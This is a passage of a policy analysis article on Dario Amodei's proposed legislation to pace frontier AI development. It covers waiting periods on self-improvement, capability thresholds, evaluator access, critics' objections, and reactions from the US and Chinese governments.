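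The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing more strictly in *How to pace the US frontier*, as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei's definition doesn't specify a level, so a company could claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed.

His September plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
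2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

### A law with a waiting period

The November essay turned the second step into an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five parts. Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.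 A waiting period would slow self-improvement, and an agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic had already asked for part of this in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes its proposal for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, modeled on American aviation safety. The rules would have covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November outline explicitly covers training and internal use, which now account for much of the danger.

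The most specific proposed limit is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Amodei's aim is to keep the process from "accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

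The difference between a 14-day wait and a 90-day wait becomes large only if AI makes development very fast. The table shows how many generations fit into a year if each model helps to build the next and work on the next begins when the wait ends.

| Time needed to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
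| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6 | 4 |

A 90-day wait would limit each company to about four rounds of the loop a year, however good its models became at research. It would not limit how large each step could be, so four very large steps would still be legal. A company could also release a series of models that were each only somewhat better than the last, and argue that none was "much more capable". Anthropic's own rule is stricter here because it covers any new model that advances the frontier.

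The waits would also add up slowly to the year or two that Amodei wants. Four 90-day waits make about a year, and even that assumes research stops during them, although companies could keep using their older models.

Amodei prefers blocking models above a capability level to capping computing power, and would let an agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, choose the levels. He has named a judge and would make compliance compulsory, but has proposed no measure or values. OpenAI has named a measure, but has not said what number would trigger a stop, who would judge or what the penalty would be. A law combining the two proposals would come closer to a complete stop condition than either does, but the number would still have to be set.

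### The critics

Some critics think Amodei asks for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. His main objection is that everything depends on the regulator, yet Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also argues that if only rich companies could follow the rules, they would be able to write them and shut out newcomers.

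The second complaint is weaker than the first. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier developers, so it wouldn't affect a small company until it became large. The complaint is partly right about a newcomer close to the frontier, and Anthropic, which is already there, would gain from anything that slowed such a rival. The worry about officials deserves a better answer than Amodei gave. An agency able to stop a training run could do so for political reasons, and his outline, as reported, has no appeal procedure.

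Others think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. After the first essay, Ro Khanna, another House Democrat, had called for a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability for developers, and asked Amodei to publish his estimate of the probability of doom.

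A ban is a simple action, but deciding when to impose it would be difficult, because somebody would have to judge whether a planned model would be too powerful to control before anyone had built it. Pachocki's score and Amodei's thresholds are meant to help with that judgement. The advantage of a ban is that it would not lapse when a company announced better monitors.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's outline but doubts that it would have much force. He can't see how to write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he takes it as a warning that Anthropic has one framework for California's law and another for its own use. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued.

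He also pointed to a line in Anthropic's share prospectus warning investors that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers write prospectuses to prevent lawsuits, so the line is poor evidence of what Amodei intends. But it does make clear that investors should not read his essays as commitments, and outsiders have no better reason to read them that way.

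Anthropic has not published its own perplexity scores. Nathan Calvin suspects that METR saw equivalent figures in its private review, and thinks Anthropic should release them whether or not it likes the measure. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks securities law may be the obstacle, since the company's communications are restricted until 14 December. What Anthropic publishes after that date will be a small sign of how far it will go towards a shared limit.

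### Washington and Beijing

Neither of the two governments that matter most has accepted the argument for slowing down. Their recorded objections were to the September essay, but they also apply to the later legislative outline and perplexity proposal.

President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Two weeks later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported. A regulator with the power to block training needs an act of Congress, so Amodei's plan has no obvious route into law for now.

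Trump's objection is about relative speed, and Amodei partly shares it, because he also thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. But he argues that the United States can take time to be careful if it also holds China back, so in the first essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also called for action against smuggling and against remote access to data centres abroad. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an extra year or two spent on alignment would use up that lead unless China slowed down as well.

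But the measures meant to make a slowdown safe for America make it unattractive to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that accepted a common perplexity limit would be agreeing to stop at a point that export controls were already meant to keep it from reaching.

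Chinese leaders say they want cooperation on AI safety, and the incident channel agreed after the September summit is a start. Amodei welcomed it in his second essay. The channel lets the two governments tell each other about accidents, but checking whether the other's laboratories had stopped would require much more.
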